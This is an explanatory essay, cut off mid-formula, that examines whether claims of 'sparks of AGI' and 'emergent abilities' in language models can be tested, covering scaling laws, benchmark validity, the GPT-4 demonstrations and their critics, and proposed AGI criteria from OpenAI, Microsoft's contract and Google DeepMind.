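# "Sparks of AGI" and "emergent abilities": whether such claims about AI can be tested, and what the measurements show

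## Two kinds of claim and what a criterion would have to state

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system as broadly capable as people, though researchers have never agreed on a definition. An emergent ability, in the sense that started the debate, is one that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. Two papers published within a year of each other did much to popularize these terms. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues named emergent abilities and collected dozens of examples. In March 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on their trials of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They thought the model showed the first signs of AGI.

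"Sparks of AGI" places a single system near AGI, while the claim of "emergent abilities" describes how a family of systems changes with size. People can state either claim so loosely that no result would contradict it.

### Tokens, loss and scale

A language model is a program that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce an answer, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

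The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. During training a computer works through a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the actual token would have had a higher probability. The average error on ordinary text is the pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens,

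loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it).

A model would have a loss of zero if it gave every correct token a probability of 1, and a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, if it gave each a probability of 1/4. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs; Wei and colleagues put it at 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. "Scale" can mean parameters, data or training compute, and the three have mostly increased together.

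A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to scale. The usual form is a power law, loss = a × C^(−b), where C is compute and the constants a and b are fitted to completed training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same percentage, about 11% if b is 0.05. Such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude, but they cannot hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle.

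The formula forecasts only loss, and only on text like the training text, as Kearns (2025) stresses in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. It contains no term for whether a model can add or write a program. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that because any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model might write, performance on it can change fast while the average moves smoothly, much as daily weather varies more than the seasonal average. Their clearest example was three-digit addition, where versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%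 when the model roughly doubled in size, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

### The four parts of a criterion

Benchmark percentages depend on the choice of task and metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the phenomenon a researcher cares about, the task that stands in for it, the metric that turns answers into a score, and the claim the researcher then makes. A benchmark is the task and the metric together. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise.

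The same task can be scored with other metrics. If the correct sum is 7,913, exact match gives zero to both 7,914 and an unrelated word. A continuous metric, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct digits, would distinguish between them.

An operational criterion fixes these choices in advance, so that a result could count against the claim. Its four parts are easiest to see in a modest claim.

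| Part | What it might state for "this model can add four-digit numbers" |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of exactly right sums among 1,000 pairs, drawn at random from the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers |
| Test conditions | One fixed prompt with two worked examples; one try per sum; no calculator; room to write out the carrying |
| Threshold | At least 95% right |
| Result that would count against the claim | A score too far below 95% for luck in the draw to explain, with no change of prompt afterwards |

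The conditions affect what the test measures. Adding a calculator makes it a different test, and the software around the model, known as the harness, determines whether the model has one. Drawing questions at random guards against contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. A model that had memorised a few thousand sums would gain almost nothing from them here.

The model size at which an ability appears can depend on the threshold. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which scored 8% on addition. Their threshold is the score expected from random guessing, which is close to zero for a three-digit sum. With a threshold of 50%, addition would emerge only at 175 billion parameters. Neither threshold is wrong, but a dispute over when the ability appeared can't be settled until both sides state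 which threshold they are using.

A test of 1,000 sums has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points near the threshold, so a score of 94% would leave the claim open and a score of 90% would refute it. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The ban on changing the prompt is needed because a defender could otherwise blame every failure on how the tester asked the question.

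The emergence claim comes closer to meeting this standard. The definition in Wei and colleagues includes a quantity (the score on a named task) and a rough threshold (clearly above chance), although it gives no sizes for "smaller" and "larger" models. A steady climb in scores from the smallest model upward would count against the claim. "Sparks" is a metaphor, and the claim would be testable only with a definition of AGI and a statement of how much of it counts as a spark.

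### Construct validity

Addition is an easy case because the test is very nearly the ability itself. Nobody can sample "reasoning" or "intelligence" in this way. Psychologists faced the same problem with traits such as personality, and they use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the classic 1955 statement by Cronbach and Meehl, in which the question arises for any quality that is "not operationally defined". A criterion can therefore have all four parts and still fail to measure the intended quality. For example, a model might pass a fixed threshold on a fixed set of puzzles that have little to do with reasoning.

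A test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure because of the questions it uses. Bean and colleagues cite a school mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. In their review, 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. These shares are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

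Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used model scores to check whether benchmarks measure the concepts they are meant to measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank models in much the same order, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not rank the models similarly. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, yet its accuracy score ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for their commercial models.

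For capabilities, the second expectation failed, because tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as well as reasoning tests agreed with each other. This matters for claims of general intelligence. It could mean that the models have one broad ability that shows up everywhere, or that the tests cannot tell abilities apart, in which case ten high scores amount to one finding. Kearns gives a reason for caution about the first reading. When researchers apply to language models the statistical methods that psychologists use to extract human abilities from test scores, the dominant factor is largely a proxy for the model's parameter count. Bigger models do better on nearly everything, and that pattern alone cannot show that a common ability lies behind the scores.

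### What "emergent" can mean

The emergence claim has a further problem, because its key word has several meanings that came to the field from different places.

The oldest meaning of "emergence" in this debate is novelty, where a whole has properties that its parts lack. Wei and colleagues trace their usage to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that one could start from those laws and reconstruct the world, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". His opening example is a series of molecules. Ammonia turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does so at a tenth of the rate, a still heavier one does so too slowly for anyone to have observed, and a sugar molecule of some 40 atoms, for all practical purposes, never does. The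 change across the series is gradual, and Anderson reserved mathematically sharp transitions for the limit of infinitely many particles.

Sharpness is therefore a separate matter. In the language-model debate it means a change from absent to present over a narrow range of scale. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to computer science, pulls the two apart with cases on either side. When a liquid boils, its density jumps, yet liquid and gas do not differ in kind, and an experimenter can take one to the other by a path with no jump at all. Glasses, on the other hand, acquire new properties through a smooth crossover. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, draw the consequence for AI: an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as Anderson meant it. (Complex-systems scientists such as Krakauer, Krakauer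 and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, ask for evidence of a different sort, a simpler description of what goes on inside the system.)

Unpredictability is different again, because it depends on the forecaster as well as the system. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it, and the metals did not change in that time. Wei and colleagues infer unpredictability from their definition of emergent abilities. They write that these abilities are absent from smaller models and "thus" nobody can predict them by extrapolating those models' performance. That is true for a forecaster who extends a flat line of near-zero scores, but one who tracked another quantity, such as the probability of the right answer, might see the change coming.

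Other writers call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model for it. Luccioni and Rogers (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found this usage alongside a nearly opposite one, in which "emergent" means learned from the training text. They also distinguish two versions of the first usage. If it means that the training data contained nothing relevant, outsiders cannot check the claim for commercial models with secret data, and even for open models no one had a method for tracing an output back to the text behind it. If it means only that the developers did not know what the data contained, the claim describes the developers' knowledge, not the model's abilities. For example, ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves are less surprising to someone who knows how many chess games are on the web.

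A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. For example, GPT-3's ability to do three-digit addition is new in the larger models by any reasonable threshold. It is harder to say whether the ability is sharp, because the series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Luccioni and Rogers expect that intermediate sizes would show a smooth transition. Extrapolating from the smallest models' scores would not have predicted the ability. We also can't safely call it untrained, because people have put so much arithmetic online.

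### What depends on the answer

Unpredictability is the sense of "emergent" that matters most for safety. Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, warned that harmful abilities might appear at a scale where nobody had tested for them, just as addition had. They also warned that, because a language model accepts any input, an ability can go unnoticed in a finished model until somebody happens to type the request that brings it out.

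To illustrate, they gave language models a task that they believe no such model should have: predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score used on the same defendants. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The experiment supports the worry about unnoticed abilities, since no one had built the model for this purpose. It gives less support to the worry about sudden ones, because accuracy and the racial disparity both rose gradually with model size. The paper's examples of sudden abilities are all harmless skills such as addition. They inferred from these examples that dangerous skills would behave in the same way, which was a reasonable inference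 to plan around.

Scaling laws make large training runs much less risky, as Ganguli and colleagues observed, because the developer knows roughly how much the loss will improve for the money spent. Kearns attributes the explosion of investment in AI during the 2020s largely to faith in these laws. Investors who think a little more scaling will produce AGI have a reason to fund it, and legislators who think so have a reason to act early. Policy and regulatory frameworks also increasingly refer to benchmarks, as Bean and colleagues note. Overestimating or underestimating what a model can do can therefore cause serious harm. Kearns's examples include patients harmed when medical systems go into use too early, and governments that respond badly to changes in the labour market because they cannot see them clearly.

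## Evidence from demonstrations: the "sparks" report on GPT-4

Microsoft researchers first saw GPT-4 in September 2022, six months before its public release. In the This American Life radio documentary *Greetings, People Of Earth*, David Kestenbaum describes a demonstration at the company's headquarters, after which a limited number of staff got access on condition that they told nobody. They spent the following weeks inventing things to ask the model, and a small group met every Friday to compare notes. Fourteen researchers wrote up the trials in the 154-page "sparks" report. AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* says they were helping to build GPT-4 into Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and had six months with an unrestricted copy from before OpenAI fine-tuned the model for the public.

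"Sparks of AGI" puts little weight on standard benchmarks. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, gave three reasons in an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) the month the paper was published. First, GPT-4's training data were secret and might include any published test. Google had hidden a code in BIG-bench, its large suite of test tasks, to guard against this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Second, the usual benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4. Third, many of the abilities that interested the team had no answer key. If GPT-4 writes a film review that differs from the human one in the dataset, GPT-4's may be better. So the researchers made up their own tasks and judged the answers themselves.

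### Eggs, a unicorn and a cat

One task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. The older ChatGPT proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and adding the laptop, the bottle and the nail in that order.

In the best-known task, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. GPT-4 had learned from text alone, yet its code drew a crude unicorn, with an oval body, four rectangles for legs, a mane and a yellow triangle for the horn. A colleague, Ece Kamar, suspected that the model had memorised somebody's drawing. The team therefore deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn, which it placed on the head.

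Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave GPT-4 a puzzle of the kind psychologists use to test for theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs, which may be false. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. Lee asked what everyone would think when they came back. GPT-4 answered that John would expect the cat to be in the basket and Mark would expect it to be in the box. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box, and that the box and basket think nothing. According to the review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), the "sparks" report concluded that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind".

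The model also failed at simple things, and Lee called it "both smarter and dumber than any person you have ever met". It was terrible at tic-tac-toe, made elementary arithmetic mistakes, and confidently gave the wrong location for a McDonald's in Seattle's airport.

### The definition and the strength of the claim

*Sparks of AGI* takes its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. That statement lists reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. According to *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023), the report uses "AGI" to mean a system with broad abilities of this kind at or above human level. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

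They acknowledged that this was imprecise. The report begins by calling intelligence a "multifaceted and elusive concept", and near the end they say they might need a more robust definition. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, bring up both passages when they criticise the report in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The authors also conceded that their method was subjective and informal. Bubeck said in the interview that we recognise intelligence when we see it but "it's very hard to define".

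Bender and Hanna object to the source of the definition. The 1994 statement appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* after the publication of *The Bell Curve*, a book that tied social inequality to differences in IQ. The statement defended IQ testing and asserted that racial groups differ in average IQ. That is a good reason to look for another source, but it doesn't settle whether the seven abilities make a usable list. The bigger problem for testing the claim is that the list includes no way to measure the abilities.

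The claim varies in strength. According to the abstract, GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus singled out a bolder sentence, in which GPT-4 attains "a form of general intelligence". In the interview, Bubeck distinguished lower-case general intelligence, which he thought GPT-4 had, from upper-case AGI, which it lacked because it could not remember earlier sessions or easily learn new concepts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI".

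"Sparks of AGI" adopts a definition that includes both learning and planning, and Bubeck granted that GPT-4 could not plan ahead either. In his example, GPT-4 was given a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asked to change one digit so that the total changed in a given way. To reach 615, for instance, one has to try different digits until one finds that 21 must become 22. GPT-4 would pick a digit more or less at random and then make further mistakes to justify the first. It therefore fell short of the paper's definition on both planning and learning, which is presumably why the paper calls it "incomplete".

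### From striking answers to "early AGI"

The report starts from GPT-4's striking answers and infers abilities that memorization cannot explain, then general ability, and finally an early form of AGI. Each inference requires more evidence than the one before.

The demonstrations establish that GPT-4 could give striking answers. One recognisable unicorn refutes the claim that a model trained on text could not draw, but it gives little information about how often the model would succeed. One success in one try is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 5%.

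Memorisation is harder to rule out. Bubeck was sure that no TikZ unicorn existed online, since nobody would draw one in a mathematical language. Marcus replied that outsiders had to take this on faith, because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) argues that it is "virtually impossible" to verify what any closed model's training set contains. The researchers' best answer is the test in which they removed the horn from the unicorn's code. Even if GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn, it had no stored copy of this altered one, so it must have worked out from the code where the head was.

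The cat puzzle lacks this protection because simple false-belief puzzles are common online, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out, and a new one tends to match the pattern of many old ones. Small changes to a puzzle can show whether a model is relying on that pattern. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives the example of Natalie, who puts a ring in box A and leaves, after which Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly said that Natalie would look in box A, but it answered wrongly when the puzzle was changed so that she never left the room. GPT-4 scored only 60% on one set of theory-of-mind questions. But the 2025 review cites an experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

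Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, investigated the question about memory with a controlled experiment. They took 11 tasks that language models do well and changed a rule in each while leaving the reasoning the same. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten, it is 100. A model that has learned how to add should be able to do both. For drawing, they asked for code to show an object upside down or rotated, and banned the ready-made rotation command. They also used simple questions to check that the model had understood the new rule, such as which number comes next in base 9.

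GPT-4 did consistently worse on the altered versions. On most tasks the models still did better than chance, so Wu and colleagues concluded that they had some transferable skill but also relied on procedures that work only in the familiar case. People would probably make more mistakes in base 9 too, which makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. A drop can also have a narrow cause. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) looked at letter puzzles with an altered alphabet, on which GPT-4 had done much worse than people. Once the model could write and run code to count positions in the alphabet, it performed about as well as the human participants, so the trouble, at least on those puzzles, had been with counting.

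So memory alone does not explain what GPT-4 did, and the second step holds in that weak form. The third step, to general ability, depends on the choice of examples. The report's tasks covered a broad range: mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. But performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party making the claim chose the set. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection against all claims of this type. Nobody had fixed beforehand how many failures, or which ones, would count against generality, and the report classed the failures on tic-tac-toe and the airport restaurant as limitations.

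Bender objects that the report lacks construct validity. A bar exam has some connection to a human lawyer's work, but nobody had shown that it measures anything comparable in a language model. Bubeck was aware of the problem. GPT-4 passed mock software engineering interviews, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the interview website. He called the obvious headline, that Amazon could hire it, "a little bit misleading", because interviewers assume that a candidate can remember things from one day to the next.

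The strongest defence of the report's approach is that exploration has to come before measurement. A benchmark of fixed questions can find only the abilities its designers thought of, and it would probably not have included a drawing of a unicorn with a missing horn. Interaction, creativity and the use of unfamiliar tools are also hard to score with an answer key. This defence seems right, and later research supports it, since Wu and colleagues cite the report's drawings as background to their own drawing test. The report is therefore a good source of hypotheses about generality, but those hypotheses had to be tested separately.

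The last step, from general ability to an early AGI, depends mostly on how AGI is defined. Marcus asked whether a calculator, Siri or the early chatbot Eliza could count as an early yet incomplete AGI. Baum and Villasenor make a point that could serve as a reply, though they don't address it to Marcus. They say that nobody sorts animal species into intelligent and unintelligent, because animal intelligence comes in degrees along many dimensions, and that AI may be the same. But a claim about degrees needs a scale, and "Sparks of AGI" gives none. It is hard to think of any result, short of complete failure, that would have shown GPT-4 was *not* an early and incomplete version of AGI.

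### Who asked the questions and who marked the answers

Outsiders could never run the model tested in the report. From March 2023 they could try the same prompts on the public GPT-4, but if they could not reproduce an answer, the public model's fine-tuning might be the reason. Marcus also passed on a worry from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data, so a puzzle might stop being new soon after someone tried it.

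The report came from researchers at Microsoft, which had a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. AIwire noted that declaring an early victory in the race to AGI could be good for Microsoft's image, whether or not the claim was true. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by Baum and Villasenor, saw the report as an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches". Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois was milder in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), finding "some interesting phenomena" followed by "some really over-the-top claims".

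Some of those involved in the report began as sceptics, which counts in its favour. Lee had worried that Microsoft was putting too much money into this technology. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician on the team, thought that language models bluffed in the way his wife, a psychologist, could pass for a mathematician for a couple of minutes with phrases she had picked up. He changed his mind after long mathematical conversations with GPT-4. A financial interest also doesn't make a result false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that the risk when a claimant also picks the test is that one party controls both the exam and the certificate.

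Still, the people who devised the questions also marked the answers, and they knew which model had written them, so their expectations could have affected the marks. "Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims", a 2024 conference paper by Patrick Altmeyer and three colleagues at Delft University of Technology, argues that AI research invites people to see signs of AGI that are not there. It cites a 1944 experiment in which viewers saw human-like stories in shapes that moved at random.

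Altmeyer and colleagues' own experiments test a different claim, made in 2023 by Gurnee and Tegmark, that language models contain maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark had used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict some outside quantity from the numbers inside a network. Their probes recovered latitude and longitude from a model's internal response to place names. Altmeyer and colleagues got a rough map out of an untrained network, with its weights still at their random starting values. They fed it noisy coordinates for places in the ten top-ranked football nations, along with many columns of random numbers. A probe on the result could still roughly locate places that it had not been fitted to. This is only limited evidence against Gurnee and Tegmark's claim, because the untrained network was given coordinates, while the language models were given only names. But it does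 show that a probe can easily succeed, even on a network that has learned nothing.

Their test with birds is stronger. They took a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify statements by the US Federal Reserve, and fitted a probe to predict inflation from the model's internal numbers. The probe did about as well as a simple forecast from past inflation. Then they gave the model made-up sentences about birds, including one that warned of "dovelation". The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about growing numbers of birds and lower inflation for sentences about shrinking numbers, though the effect was weaker than for sentences about prices.

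Neither experiment involved GPT-4, and the "sparks" authors held conversations with their model instead of probing its insides, so these results don't refute the report. The argument about hypothesis tests does carry over. Altmeyer and colleagues treat AGI as the hypothesis that needs proving, against the default that an output merely reflects the training data. A common form of confirmation bias, they write, is to ask how likely a result would be if the favoured hypothesis were true and never how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. The weight of a demonstration depends on both:

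P(answer, given general ability) / P(answer, given no general ability).

Suppose a generally able model would solve the cat puzzle 95% of the time, and a model that had only absorbed many similar puzzles would solve it 90% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of general ability. The second probability is surely lower for the unicorn's horn, but nobody measured it.

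### The claim since 2023

One long-time AI researcher told Kestenbaum that next-word prediction would improve only up to a point, perhaps not much beyond GPT-4. Systems built on next-word prediction have since far surpassed GPT-4. Their success doesn't settle the 2023 claim, because it is compatible with GPT-4 either having or lacking general intelligence.

Bubeck had moved to OpenAI by March 2025, when he debated Bender publicly. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he still held that benchmarks do not show understanding, and that one can judge it only by interacting with a system and probing how deep its understanding goes. Understanding, he said, was "in the eye of the beholder". He described language models as both spark and parrot, Bender's term for a program that mimics text without understanding it, and thought the balance was shifting. Bender answered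 that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden. If understanding is in the eye of the beholder, the claim has become harder to test than it was in 2023.

In the 2023 interview, Bubeck had come much closer to giving a criterion. He said there would be "just no ambiguity" once a system could prove theorems that people did not know how to prove, which GPT-4 could not do. His example was a future model proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

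## Proposed criteria for artificial general intelligence

A system could pass Bubeck's test by proving a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove, and still be unable to do anything else. Anyone proposing a criterion for *general* intelligence has to decide which abilities count, how good a system must be at each, and how to combine the results.

The people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" left these questions open. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that could work almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested it in 2001 as the title of a colleague's book. Researchers have since proposed many tests, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that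 none is generally accepted.

### Economic value: OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft contract

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company does not list the jobs, specify a measure of performance, or define what share of work would count as "most". Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet that description without being able to do physical work such as bricklaying.

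A tester would have to supply the details that the charter's definition leaves out. One way is to weight each occupation by the total wages people earn in it, and to count the definition as unmet if the occupations in which the system outperforms people account for less than half of all wages. The result would depend on whether physical work is included. It would also depend on the date, because a service's share of economic value shrinks when machines make it cheap. A system that outperformed people at 60% of work by value could fall below half a few years later without getting any worse.

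The main objection to the charter's definition is that economic value differs from intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. A defender of the charter could reply that it requires superiority at most work, which no phone has, and that the public most needs to know about the effect on work. That is a fair reason to focus on work, but it doesn't measure whether a system meets the definition.

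For several years, a great deal of money depended on deciding when AGI had arrived, with no measurement to settle the question. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) collected the changing wording of this condition in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. At first, OpenAI made this decision itself. Fortune (2024) quoted the company's description of its structure, under which "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licences exclude such a system.

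In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The report cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

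The profit threshold is closer to an operational criterion than the charter is, because it sets a figure for a measurable quantity. The phrase "able to generate" still leaves room for argument, since a party could declare AGI before any of the money came in. The iPhone objection also applies in full. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term, because OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and the threshold marked the point at which its systems could generate enough profit to pay those returns in full.

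On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company (OpenAI 2025; Fortune 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end with the panel's verdict or in 2030, whichever came first, while its access to models and products would run through 2032 regardless. The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what definition of AGI they would apply.

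The panel's role in the contract lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

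In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the scale. A general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso because it plays only the board game Go. The chatbots of about 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

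"Levels of AGI" places early, incomplete AGI on a scale, which "Sparks of AGI" did not do. A system that falls short of the median skilled adult on most tasks is not Competent. Whether a system meets that standard can depend on how tasks are counted. Translation could count as one task or as several thousand, one for each pair of languages, and a model that translates well would look much broader under the second count.

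*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that Morris and colleagues classify systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are. These grades better describe systems of intermediate breadth, but they too require someone to decide what counts as one task.

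In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind when they did the work, proposed comparing AI systems with people across ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Testers would give the system private tasks for each faculty and have an outside party check the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's result in each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

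The same Japanese translation could put a system above the median on one scale and below it on the other, because the comparison groups differ. The median adult with a secondary education cannot translate Japanese, but the median skilled adult in *Levels of AGI* presumably can.

Burnell and colleagues consider a score below the median in any faculty a significant weakness, and they think a system with such a score will probably struggle with some real-world work. They do not set a score at which they would declare AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures everything that people can do. Their framework can therefore provide evidence against a claim of AGI more easily than it can confirm one.

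For now it can do neither with much confidence, because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Choosing what to test is also a problem. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence will then depend on its harness, the software and tools around it. They argue that testers may be unable to separate the model from the rest, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and that a bare model's score would be a poor guide to the product people use.

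### Ten domains with equal weight

Hendrycks and colleagues specify a score for AGI, which they define as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency. They take the abilities to test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of correlations between human test scores. The theory has shaped most modern intelligence tests.

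The criteria cover ten domains, each worth 10 points divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. People pose the tasks and grade the answers. Only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
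| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a zero for reasoning, including zeros for theory of mind and planning. "Sparks of AGI" agreed about planning but credited an early version of the same model with very advanced theory of mind. One of the sample questions from Hendrycks and colleagues resembles the altered puzzles that earlier models failed. In it, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, Mary carries it to the cashier, and the model must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same ability when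 they choose different questions and different standards for a pass.

The 100% threshold is very demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it requires mastering every domain they test, which is more than a college degree requires. A blind professor would lose the points for visual processing but would still be considered generally intelligent. Scoring below 100% is therefore weak evidence that a system is less general than a person, though a zero for storing new memories is more serious.

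The total has drawn more criticism than the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain at once, which a simple average cannot show. It varies an exponent *p* in the formula that combines the scores. With a standard family of averages of this kind,

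total = ( (x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10 )^(1/p),

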